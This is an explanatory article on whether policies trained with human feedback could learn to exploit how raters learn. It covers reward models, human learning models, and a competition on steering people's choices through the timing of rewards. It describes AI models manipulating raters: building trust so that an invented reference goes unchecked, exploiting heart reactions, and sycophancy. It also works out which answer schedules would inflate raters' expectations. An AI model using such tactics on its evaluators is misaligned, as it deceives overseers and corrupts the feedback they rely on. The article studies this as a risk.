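# Do policies trained on human feedback learn to exploit how raters learn?

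## How human feedback trains a model, and what exploiting a rater's learning would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and companies still use it, alongside newer methods, to turn raw language models into assistants. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. As they rate, both groups get used to a model's style, come to trust or distrust it, and get tired.

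A model trained on people's ratings might therefore learn to produce outputs that change the raters so that its later outputs score better. The basic theory of RLHF leaves out this possibility. It raises three separate questions: whether anyone can exploit the way people learn, whether ordinary training gives a model an incentive to do so, and whether any model has done it.

### From ratings to a trained model

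A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Developers therefore begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI used roughly ten thousand examples for InstructGPT, the model whose recipe ChatGPT followed. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns an input into an output, and here it means the model in training.

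Next, the policy generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. People can't rate every answer the policy will produce during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which replaces the rater's judgment from then on.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

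P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the scores change more when the rater picks B.

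In the last step, the policy answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the current and starting policies. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting one.

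Lambert points out that standard RLHF has no state transitions. In most reinforcement learning, an action affects the situation the agent faces next, as when a thermostat turns on the heater and changes the temperature it will face a minute later. In RLHF, the prompt comes from a dataset, the policy gives one answer, the answer gets one score, and the episode ends. The next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer.

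The other feature is that the raters have finished their work by the time the policy is learning. The policy trains against a fixed record of their earlier choices, most of them about answers from an earlier version of itself. It can affect a rater only if the developers collect more ratings. They usually do, because ratings of recent outputs make better training data; Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Repeating the cycle with new ratings of the updated policy's outputs and a retrained reward model is called iterated RLHF.

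### The rater state

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a score but has no term for the rater or for what the rater saw earlier. It assumes that a rater's judgment depends only on the answers, so it treats disagreement between raters, or between one rater's earlier and later judgments, as noise that averages out with enough labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write down the version that drops this assumption. The score now depends on a rater state s:

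P(A preferred to B, in state s) = sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s)).

The rater state, s, is whatever a rater carries over from earlier items that affects the next judgement, such as expectations, trust or fatigue. An ordinary reward model has no access to s, so it fits an average over the raters' states. Collecting more labels averages out random differences between states but doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.

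Training can also amplify the effect. If the shared lean raises the fraction of raters who pick A from 50% to 53%, the gap between the fitted scores widens by 0.12. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies its odds of producing A over B by e^(0.12/β). At β = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but report no measurements of raters. They also note that the available datasets usually omit what a rater had seen before each judgement, which makes the hypothesis hard to check after the fact. The rater's state they have in mind is caused by working conditions, above all long exposure to distressing material, and not by the policy.

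*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how an AI can change the person who evaluates it. The model gives the person a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects an evaluation. The AI's actions can alter this state from one step to the next, so what it does now can affect how the person evaluates it later.

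### Two ways to gain from a rater

If a rater prefers longer answers regardless of their content, a policy that pads its answers will get higher ratings. Padding will work as well on the first answer the rater sees as on the hundredth. The policy is exploiting a fixed bias, which is a weakness the rater would show on any single item.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users leave on its messages. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training weighted the hearts too heavily, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This exploited a habit users already had, so the model did not have to change how they reacted first.

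Suppose a different rater checks the references in each answer. The first dozen answers are careful and every reference holds up, so the rater gradually stops checking. The thirteenth contains an invented reference, and the rater gives it full marks. A rater who hadn't seen the earlier answers would have caught the mistake, so the extra marks are due to the first twelve. A policy exploits rater learning when it produces outputs because they change the rater in ways that raise later ratings.

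In that definition, "because" means that training made the early answers more common due to their effect on the later ratings. The policy need not have planned or intended this. If the policy gave careful answers only because raters like them, the invented reference got through by luck. Similarly, if a rater grows lenient out of boredom, the policy benefits without having learned to cause the boredom.

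In principle, one can distinguish a fixed bias from an effect of learning simply by giving each answer to a new rater or shuffling the order of the answers. The padded answer would keep its advantage, while the invented reference would lose its advantage because it depends on what the rater saw earlier. Telling whether the policy exploited the rater's learning or benefited from it by luck also requires looking at how the training works.

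A rater who learns to trust a model may be right to do so. Someone who has watched a model do arithmetic correctly for a month saves time by no longer checking the sums. The problem starts when ratings rise without the answers getting better.

### What would have to be true

A policy can learn to exploit rater learning only if three conditions hold together:

1. Judgements depend on history. The rater's verdict on an item varies with what came before it.
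2. The policy's outputs shape that history. Enough of what the rater has seen came from the policy for its outputs to make a difference.
3. Training credits earlier outputs for later ratings. When a high rating arrives, the algorithm strengthens the outputs that prepared the ground for it as well as the output that received it.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people's judgements depend on what they have seen before, in a task close to an RLHF task. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one drive was faster and the other more cautious, and both were legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing.

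People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). This evidence is modest because the effect was small, neither group differed reliably from the controls, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, a single clip of the system's behaviour changed how people judged other clips, and raters in real projects see many more clips.

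The study is weaker evidence on whether a policy's outputs can shape the history, because the experimenters picked the clip and showed it only once. A better test is to choose what people see on each trial so as to influence their later choices. Several laboratory experiments have done this, and models fitted to people's trial-by-trial choices help explain why some sequences work better than others.

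No experiment on people can settle whether training credits earlier outputs, because that depends on how developers write the training procedure. In the standard single-answer set-up each answer gets credit for its own score and for nothing else. The twelve careful answers earn what careful answers earn, and the thirteenth rating never reaches them. It follows that a striking demonstration of people being steered in a laboratory leaves open whether RLHF would ever find the same trick. (Credit can leak backwards in less obvious ways, which take a longer analysis.)

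### How companies collect feedback

"Human feedback" covers several quite different arrangements, and they differ on all three conditions.

The standard way to collect human feedback is **paid pairwise comparison**. Raters, usually hired through a vendor, follow written guidelines and choose between two answers. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. On some interfaces, raters also mark how strongly they prefer one answer; an early Anthropic interface had eight levels. Training generally uses only which answer the rater preferred.

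Asking raters to compare answers gives some protection against changes in the rater, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If a run of pleasant answers puts a rater in a generous mood that adds a point to every score, the difference stays the same. A change in the rater matters here only if it alters which answer wins, as it would if the rater stopped checking references and started judging by how confident an answer sounds.

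**Rating scales** lack this protection. A rater gives one answer a mark from 1 to 5, and a generous mood raises the mark. Developers mostly train on comparisons, but they build some of these from ratings by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. If the two marks come from different points in a session, a change in the rater's mood can affect which answer ranks higher.

With **end-of-conversation scores**, the rater judges the whole conversation after it ends. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer well should ask a question first, but a rater who sees only the question cannot tell whether asking it was a good move. The paper's algorithm compares complete conversations and credits each turn for its effect on the final judgment. In the paper's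 teaching experiment, an AI judge supplied the preferences, so the policy had no human rater to influence. With a human rater, the same method would reward an early remark that won the rater over, just as it rewards a useful question.

**Thumbs up or down from users** and similar one-tap reactions come from people who may have used the same assistant for months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. One-tap reactions can be scarce. In the Meta project, about one message in a thousand received a heart. Han and colleagues gave their reward model up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, so it could in principle learn that the same reply earns more hearts after a friendly chat. The policy could do little to exploit this, because training took the conversation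 so far as given, sampled four candidate replies and made the best-scoring one more likely.

| Form of feedback | Do judgements depend on history? | Do the policy's outputs shape that history? | Does training credit earlier outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid pairwise comparison | Less: general leniency cancels | Partly, over a batch or a contract | Not in the standard set-up |
| Rating scale | More: leniency moves every mark | Partly, over a batch or a contract | Not in the standard set-up |
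| End-of-conversation score | Yes, by design | Yes: the policy wrote half of the conversation | Yes, within the conversation |
| Thumbs from users | Probably, over months of use | Yes, for regular users | Usually not; it depends on the design |

Newer methods don't need explicit ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the training signal. If the user asks for a more direct answer, the same model, given that message, has a better idea of what its first reply should have been, and training penalises the filler in that reply. A user who has stopped checking the replies sends fewer corrections, so under this method they would look much like a satisfied user.

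The cycle is also getting shorter. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and can produce a new version of its coding model every five hours. A programmer can react to one version in the morning and use its successor that afternoon, still with the habits and expectations they formed using the earlier one.

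## What fitted models say about how people learn from one trial to the next

Psychologists mostly study how expectations change by having people gamble for points, money or snacks. The participants don't judge text, but these experiments are a good place to start because a researcher can set every outcome, record every choice and fit an equation to each person's learning.

A policy can exploit a rater's learning only if the rater's expectations change predictably enough after each answer. Researchers have found several regularities in how people learn, but they disagree about some of the ones that would be most useful to a manipulator.

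### One expectation, updated after every trial

The most common task is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between two machines without knowing how often each one pays. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version in which one machine pays on 20% of plays and the other on 80%.

The basic model gives the player an expectation, V, for each machine. After each play, the expectation for the chosen machine changes like this:

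V ← V + α(outcome − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the outcome the player received minus the outcome the player expected. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to the expectation, V. Suppose α is 0.3 and V starts at 0. A win, which counts as 1, raises V to 0.3. A second win closes 30% of the remaining gap, raising V to 0.51. A loss, which counts as 0, then lowers V to 0.36.

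Recent outcomes count the most. At a learning rate of α = 0.3, an outcome loses half its influence in about two trials, and at α = 0.1 it takes between six and seven. If raters learn like this, a policy that earns trust with a few careful answers benefits from that trust only briefly before later answers outweigh the early ones.

A second equation, the softmax rule, turns expectations into choices:

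P(choose A) = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

With two options this equals sigmoid(β(V_A − V_B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra parameter, β. It measures how consistently the player picks the option that looks better. If V_A is 0.6 and V_B is 0.4, a player with β = 5 chooses A 73% of the time, a player with β = 1 chooses it 55% of the time, and a player with β = 0 chooses it 50% of the time.

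Researchers can't observe α or β directly, so they search for the values that make a person's actual choices as probable as possible, much as developers fit a reward model to raters' choices. Suppose a player picks A and wins, picks A again and loses, then switches to B. With β fixed at 5 and both expectations starting at 0, this sequence has a probability of 0.12 under a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.19 under a rate of 0.9, so the higher rate fits better. Both rates predict the switch to B equally well, so the difference comes entirely from the second play, when the player repeated a choice that had just won. This is a serious problem, because a player who simply likes pressing the same button twice would have done that too.

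Real fits use far more than three choices. To check the method, Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players with known values of α and β, had each play 1,000 times, and fitted the model to the results. The fits recovered the true values fairly well when β was between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. They describe this kind of check as a best case because the simulated players follow the model's equations, which people probably don't.

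If we apply the model to a rater, V is how good the rater expects an assistant's next answer to be, and the outcome is how good the answer turns out to be. The expectation might affect how carefully the rater checks the answer or how generously they mark it, but this is an assumption, because in the gambling tasks an expectation only has to guide a choice between machines.

### Crediting the choice, or asking what caused the outcome

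A driver who tries a new route may arrive early because the road is better or because the lights happened to be green. The update rule credits the route in both cases. This is model-free learning, which repeats actions that led to reward. Model-based learning plans with a learned model of what leads to what, so a model-based driver would give the route less credit if green lights explained the early arrival.

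Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task to tell these apart. Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols. The first leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the second does the reverse. These probabilities never change. On whichever screen comes up, the player picks one of two further symbols, each of which pays out with its own probability. The payout probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning.

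The useful trials are the ones where something unusual happens. Suppose a player picks the first symbol, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner picks the first symbol again because it paid. A model-based learner reasons that the blue screen is worth going back to and that the second symbol is the usual way there, so this player switches. The two kinds of learner disagree only after a rare transition:

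| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Stay | Stay |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Stay | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Stay |

A rater might work with two assistants, one that usually answers from memory and one that usually searches the web. Suppose the first one happens to search and gives a perfect answer. A model-free rater credits the first assistant and trusts it more next time. A model-based rater infers that the search caused the good answer, and so thinks better of the second assistant, which usually searches.

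A policy could win over the first rater with just a lucky outcome, but it would have to mislead the second about causes, for instance by presenting a copied solution as its own reasoning.

Seventeen people played 201 trials each, and as a group they did both things. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the screen was the usual one. To measure the mixture, Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each option's value is

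V = w × V(model-based) + (1 − w) × V(model-free).

The weight w runs from 0, for a player who only repeats rewarded choices, to 1, for a player who only plans. The median was 0.39, so the typical player leaned towards repeating but also planned. The middle half of the group fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The win effect was reliable in 14 of the 17 players and the planning pattern in 10, with 7 reliably showing both. As a group, the players also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had been rewarded.

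The task can't show that w is the share of human choice that runs on habit, partly because planning hardly helps in it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) used simulations to show that a planner earns no more than a model-free learner in the original version. As a rough illustration, suppose the best symbol on one screen wins 60% of the time and the best on the other wins 50%. Choosing the right symbol at the start then gives a 57% chance of winning, against 53% for the wrong one. Even a perfect planner gains only four wins in a hundred trials, and real players don't know the probabilities. People may well plan more when planning earns them more.

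Players may also misunderstand the game. Daw and colleagues told them that each first symbol led mainly to one of the screens, but not which one. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that a player who plans carefully but misunderstands the game can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and habit. They found that people who received fuller instructions, built around a story, behaved almost entirely like planners.

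A third reading is that people repeat whole sequences of actions, a possibility *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises in its title. A player who wins after pressing left and then right might repeat both presses in the same order. That would look like model-free learning at the first step, even if the player had chosen the sequence by planning.

The dispute matters because it affects how to make raters harder to fool. Teaching them how an assistant produces its answers should help if people mostly plan from mistaken ideas of how a task works, but it would help less if they mostly repeat choices that were rewarded.

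### Learning more from good news

The update rule uses the same α whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. To test whether people do too, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people choose between pairs of symbols that paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time. They fitted a model with two learning rates, α⁺ for better-than-expected outcomes and α⁻ for worse-than-expected ones. On average, α⁺ was 0.36 and α⁻ was 0.22. In a second experiment, 35 people could lose 50 cents as well as win it, and the gap was wider, at 0.45 and 0.18. This kind of difference is called a learning-rate asymmetry.

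The first group's averages combine two different patterns. For half of the group, the model with a single learning rate fitted better, and their separate rates for good and bad news were close (0.45 and 0.41). The other half learned almost nothing from bad news, with a rate of 0.04 compared with 0.27 for good news. When both symbols in a pair paid only 25% of the time, these players settled more firmly on one symbol than the others did. They were no worse than the others at finding the better symbol when there was one.

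Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, showed 20 people the results of both the option they had picked and the one they had turned down. People again learned more from good results for the option they had picked, but they learned more from bad results for the option they had turned down. In both cases they learned more from results that suggested they had chosen correctly, a pattern that a general bias towards good news would not produce.

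People seem to give extra weight to good outcomes only when they choose freely. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues with about a hundred people. Players made some choices themselves, and the experimenters dictated others. Players gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones after free choices, but weighted them equally after dictated ones.

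If this carried over to AI assistants, people who had picked their assistant might forgive its mistakes more readily than paid annotators, who have to judge whatever they are shown. Annotators do choose freely when they pick the better of two answers, but they rarely find out whether they were right.

It is unclear how general the asymmetry is. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, reports the same bias towards good news across contexts and species. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* (2023) says that researchers have reached no consensus even on its direction. Small modelling decisions can matter. For example, many fits assume that players start out expecting to win nothing. If a player really starts out expecting to win half the time, an opening loss is disappointing, but the model treats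 it as expected.

### Why an asymmetry would be worth exploiting

What follows is arithmetic, with no data behind it. Suppose each outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A win moves the expectation up by α⁺(1 − V), and a loss moves it down by α⁻V. On average the two balance when

pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V,

which gives

V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻).

If p = 0.5, α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1, the average expectation settles at 0.75, although the outcomes average 0.5. For a person who starts at 0, the average is already about 0.67 after ten trials.

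If the same person instead gets an outcome of exactly 0.5 every time, the prediction errors fall to zero once V reaches 0.5, so the expectation stays there whatever the learning rates are. This person would think more highly of an assistant that alternates between brilliant and useless answers than of one that is reliably mediocre, even though both are equally good on average.

Swap the two rates and the result reverses. The erratic assistant now settles at 0.25, and the steady one looks twice as good.

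| α⁺ | α⁻ | Average expectation, outcomes of 1 or 0 at random | Expectation, steady outcomes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 (Lefebvre and colleagues, first group) | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 (Lefebvre and colleagues, second group) | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The best schedule therefore depends on the person. If half of a company's raters had learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and the other half had the reverse, erratic answers would gain nothing overall, because the two effects would cancel. For a policy to gain from erratic answers, it would have to distinguish the two kinds of rater, or the same rate would have to be higher in most raters. The estimates from Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the same rate is higher in many people, so it matters whether those estimates are right.

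Even then, the useless answers would get low ratings, so the policy gains only if a rater's inflated expectation also raises the ratings they give. When a rater compares two answers from the same assistant, that effect should mostly cancel out, as general leniency does.

### The habit objection

The psychologist Kentaro Katahira pointed out that habit can look like an asymmetry. People tend to repeat a choice regardless of how it turned out, and a player who ignores bad news will also repeat a choice after a loss. If the fitted model has no term for habit, it can account for the repetition only by lowering α⁻ relative to α⁺, so the fit will show an asymmetry that isn't there.

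Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated players with two equal learning rates and a strong tendency to repeat their choices. Fitting the usual two-rate model to those choices produced a clear asymmetry between the rates, but fitting a two-rate model with an added term for repetition did not.

They then ran a version of the gambling task online, with 143 people in each of two conditions. The two-rate model showed the usual asymmetry, with more learning from good news than from bad, but this disappeared when they added a repetition term that built up gradually over several earlier choices. A term based only on the last choice left some of the asymmetry in place, so earlier studies that controlled for repetition this way may not have controlled for enough of it. When Sugawara and Katahira applied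 the combined model to two older datasets, the asymmetry remained in one but not the other.

The combined model can also find an asymmetry that isn't there. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran revisited ten published experiments. For each real participant, they simulated players with equal learning rates and a realistic amount of habit, then fitted the combined model to the simulated data. The fits showed a false asymmetry in nearly every experiment, partly because participants had played too few trials. The standard fitting method also pulls the habit term towards zero, so the model attributes some of the repetition caused by habit to the learning rates.

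Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore set a harder test, checking whether the asymmetry in the real data exceeds what habit alone would produce. Several published results failed and some passed, and an asymmetry towards good news remained when they pooled all the experiments. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, likewise cite a meta-analysis that detected both an asymmetry and gradual habit. Both sides now accept a role for habit, which is notable because Palminteri helped to establish the asymmetry. The asymmetry is probably real in some people and smaller than first estimated.

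Habit may lead people to value an option more highly, as well as to choose it again. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, ran nine tasks with 351 people and reanalysed data from 350 more. Players first learned about options in separate pairs, then chose between options from different pairs. In one task, two options each gave a reward 70% of the time, but players saw the first option's pair 50 times and the second's 30 times, so they had more chances to choose the first. Across the tasks, players favoured options they had chosen often and also valued them more highly. A model that combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices fitted the data better than all the rival models the researchers tested.

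The two explanations imply different strategies for a manipulator. If the asymmetry explains people's choices, the manipulator needs the right mix of good and bad outcomes. If habit explains them, it helps to be chosen early and often, since each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The CATIE model of human choice includes this kind of inertia, along with a sensitivity to trends. An AI assistant might benefit from habit if raters keep picking a familiar style because they have picked it before.

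Anne Collins, who wrote the modelling guide with Wilson, went further in 2025. Collins argued that much of what looks like gradual updating of an expectation instead comes from working memory, which briefly holds the last few outcomes, and a habit-like process that does not depend on outcomes. If so, V may not correspond to anything in the player's head, even where the equation fits well. A rater's susceptibility would then depend heavily on how much else the rater has to remember.

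### Whether the numbers carry over

The evidence suggests that a company could not reliably use raters' learning rates from a short gambling task to predict how they will respond to a chatbot. Palminteri and colleagues found that the same people had lower learning rates when the better and worse options swapped places halfway through than when they stayed put. In 2022, Maria Eckstein and colleagues directly tested whether such measurements apply across tasks by giving 291 people three different learning tasks. How randomly someone chose in one task helped predict how randomly they chose in another, but their learning rate in one task did not predict their learning rate in another.

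Some parameters are hard to estimate even within one task. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* (2021) reports values of α⁻ too small for the fitting procedure to recover reliably. For this reason, it also tests a model in which players learn nothing from bad outcomes.

A person's learning rate can also change during a session. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, simulated 2,000 learners whose parameters could change without warning, and trained a neural network to estimate the parameters from the learners' choices. They then used the network to estimate real people's parameters at every trial. Allowing the parameters to change predicted people's choices better than holding them fixed. People with depression or bipolar disorder had less stable parameters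 than healthy people did. A sequence of answers designed around how a rater learns early in a session might therefore work badly later in it.

A policy might still be able to exploit how raters learn, but it probably couldn't rely on textbook values and would have to learn what works on its own raters.

### Predicting choices without a theory

A manipulator that can predict what people will choose next doesn't need to know why they choose it. Neural networks are good at this kind of prediction. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier trials, to predict people's next move in a bandit task. The data came from 101 people, of whom 34 had depression, 33 had bipolar disorder and 34 were healthy controls. They pressed one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers, and even the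 better button gave a reward at most a quarter of the time.

Healthy players and those with depression were less likely to repeat a choice right after it had paid off. The standard update rule predicts the opposite for any values of α and β, because a reward raises V and a higher V makes the choice more likely. The network learned the pattern from the data. A more flexible version of the update rule could also reproduce it, but the network was better at predicting the choices of people whose data it wasn't trained on.

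People also seem to explore deliberately, which the standard equations leave out because softmax can produce only random exploration. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, reanalysed the choices of 31 men who played a bandit task with four options whose payoffs kept changing. The men favoured options they were uncertain about, apparently to learn more about them. A curious rater might likewise choose an unfamiliar style of answer, which would counteract habit.

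A network can predict choices accurately, but researchers can't tell from its thousands of weights what the person is doing. The method that Ger and colleagues used gives up some accuracy to keep familiar quantities such as the learning rate. On the data from Dezfouli and colleagues, it predicted choices better than the equations with fixed parameters and worse than the unrestricted network. In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar tried another compromise, using networks of only one to four units. These often predicted choices better than the classical equations, and they were small enough for the researchers to plot how each unit responded to a win or a loss.

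Centaur, also from 2025, is a large language model (Llama 3.1 70B) that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. It predicted new participants' choices better than most of the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without working anything like a human mind.

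That criticism might not matter much to a manipulator, but it does matter that these networks learn from people playing ordinary games. A sequence of outcomes designed to steer someone probably differs from anything in that data, so a network that predicts ordinary play well could mispredict how people respond to the sequence. Dezfouli and others later tested this by building an adversary against such a network and trying it on real people.

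### From coins to judgements

In a bandit task, the outcome is external: the player's expectations don't affect whether a coin appears. A rater reading an answer usually gets no external outcome. The nearest equivalent is the rater's own impression of the answer, which the rater's expectations may already have influenced.

If a rater's impression falls halfway between an answer's real quality and what the rater expected, every prediction error is half the size it would be if the rater perceived the quality accurately. With a learning rate of α = 0.3, an assistant with an undeservedly good reputation would then lose half of the excess in about four answers instead of two.

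An uninformative cue might keep influencing a rater who learns selectively. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) examines this possibility in people who judge how painful a stimulus is or how much effort a task takes. Before each stimulus or task, they see a cue that suggests how painful or effortful it will be but carries no real information. People who learned from the true intensity would come to ignore the cue. They take longer to do so if the cue changes what they feel. If they also learn more from experiences that match the cue than from ones that contradict it, the cue's influence can last indefinitely or even grow.

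This is closer to rating than any of the gambling tasks, because people learn from their own judgement. Judging pain or effort is still very different from judging text, and a rater can often check an answer against a source or run the code. The rater's expectations can't bias the result of such a check, but a rater who trusts the assistant will check less often.

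## The Choice Engineering Competition: steering choices with equal rewards

Most learning experiments record how people choose when nobody is trying to influence them. In 2019, Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem announced a competition to find out how far someone who controls the rewards can steer people's choices. Entrants had to reward the options equally, so any preference they created had to come from the order in which people saw the outcomes.

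### The task

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) described a competition based on a two-armed bandit. A player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it held a reward, but never learns whether the other option did. Each option must hold a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, and entrants decide only which 25. A trial can have a reward on both options, one, or neither. One option is the target, and entrants compete for the highest target share, the percentage of trials on which people pick the target.

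Under these rules, a player who always picks the target collects exactly 25 rewards, and so does a player who always picks the other option. A player who chooses by coin toss collects 25 on average. A player who knew the schedule could collect as many as 50, if the two options never carried a reward on the same trial.

The organisers judged two tracks separately. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, and it was the same for every player assigned to it. The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that used the player's choices and rewards so far to set each option's reward for the next trial. A dynamic schedule can respond when a player starts choosing the other option.

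Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that the organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paired each person with one schedule. The organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well, to rank the best ones more precisely.

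### Architects and engineers

Dan and Loewenstein also wanted the competition to test whether choice engineering works better than what they call choice architecture, which governments and companies already used. Choice architecture applies qualitative principles from psychology, such as the lasting effect of first impressions. A choice engineer takes a model that predicts the probability of each choice and searches for the schedule that pushes the model's choices furthest towards the target.

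The researchers first tried both approaches on a simulated player that followed Q-learning, which combines the prediction-error update with the softmax rule. The architect's schedule put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. The engineered schedules came from a search using either Q-learning or another model called CATIE.

| Schedule | Target share for a simulated Q-learner |
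|---|---|
| Architect's schedule: target's rewards first | 55% |
| Static, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| Static, optimised for CATIE | 53% |
| Dynamic, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Dynamic, optimised for CATIE | 52% |

Engineering worked well when the model was right. When it was wrong, the engineer did worse than the architect, and being able to react to the player didn't help. Real people don't come with a known model, so the simulations couldn't show which approach would win. To help entrants tune their models, the organisers released the choices of 400 people who had already played various static schedules. (The neural adversary that Dezfouli and others built also used an earlier dataset from this task.)

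### CATIE and the static track

The organisers reported their results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein. They concluded that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Technion UK's press release about the paper, *Beyond intuition* (2025), reports that the best schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed both the schedules that used Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

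Plonsky designed CATIE with Ido Erev. The name stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, which are four tendencies that the model combines:

- **Contingent average:** the player recalls earlier moments when the last few outcomes were the same as now, and picks the option that paid best on average right after them.
- **Trend:** the player follows a recent rise or fall in what an option pays.
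- **Inertia:** the player repeats the last choice.
- **Exploration:** the player tries something else, especially after a surprise.

The contingent average is the biggest departure from Q-learning. If every second choice of the target is rewarded, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 eventually estimates the target's value at 0.59 just after a reward and 0.41 just after no reward. These estimates are backwards, because the choice after a reward is never rewarded. A player who uses contingent averages predicts the rewards correctly after seeing the pattern a few times.

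Plonsky and Erev had found signs that people look for patterns like this. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), they analysed people's choices after a risky option produced a rare win. People are fairly likely to choose the option again on the next trial and least likely on the one after that. They then become more likely to choose it over about 15 trials, before becoming less likely again. People would not show this wave if they kept one expectation of the option's payoff and raised or lowered it after each outcome.

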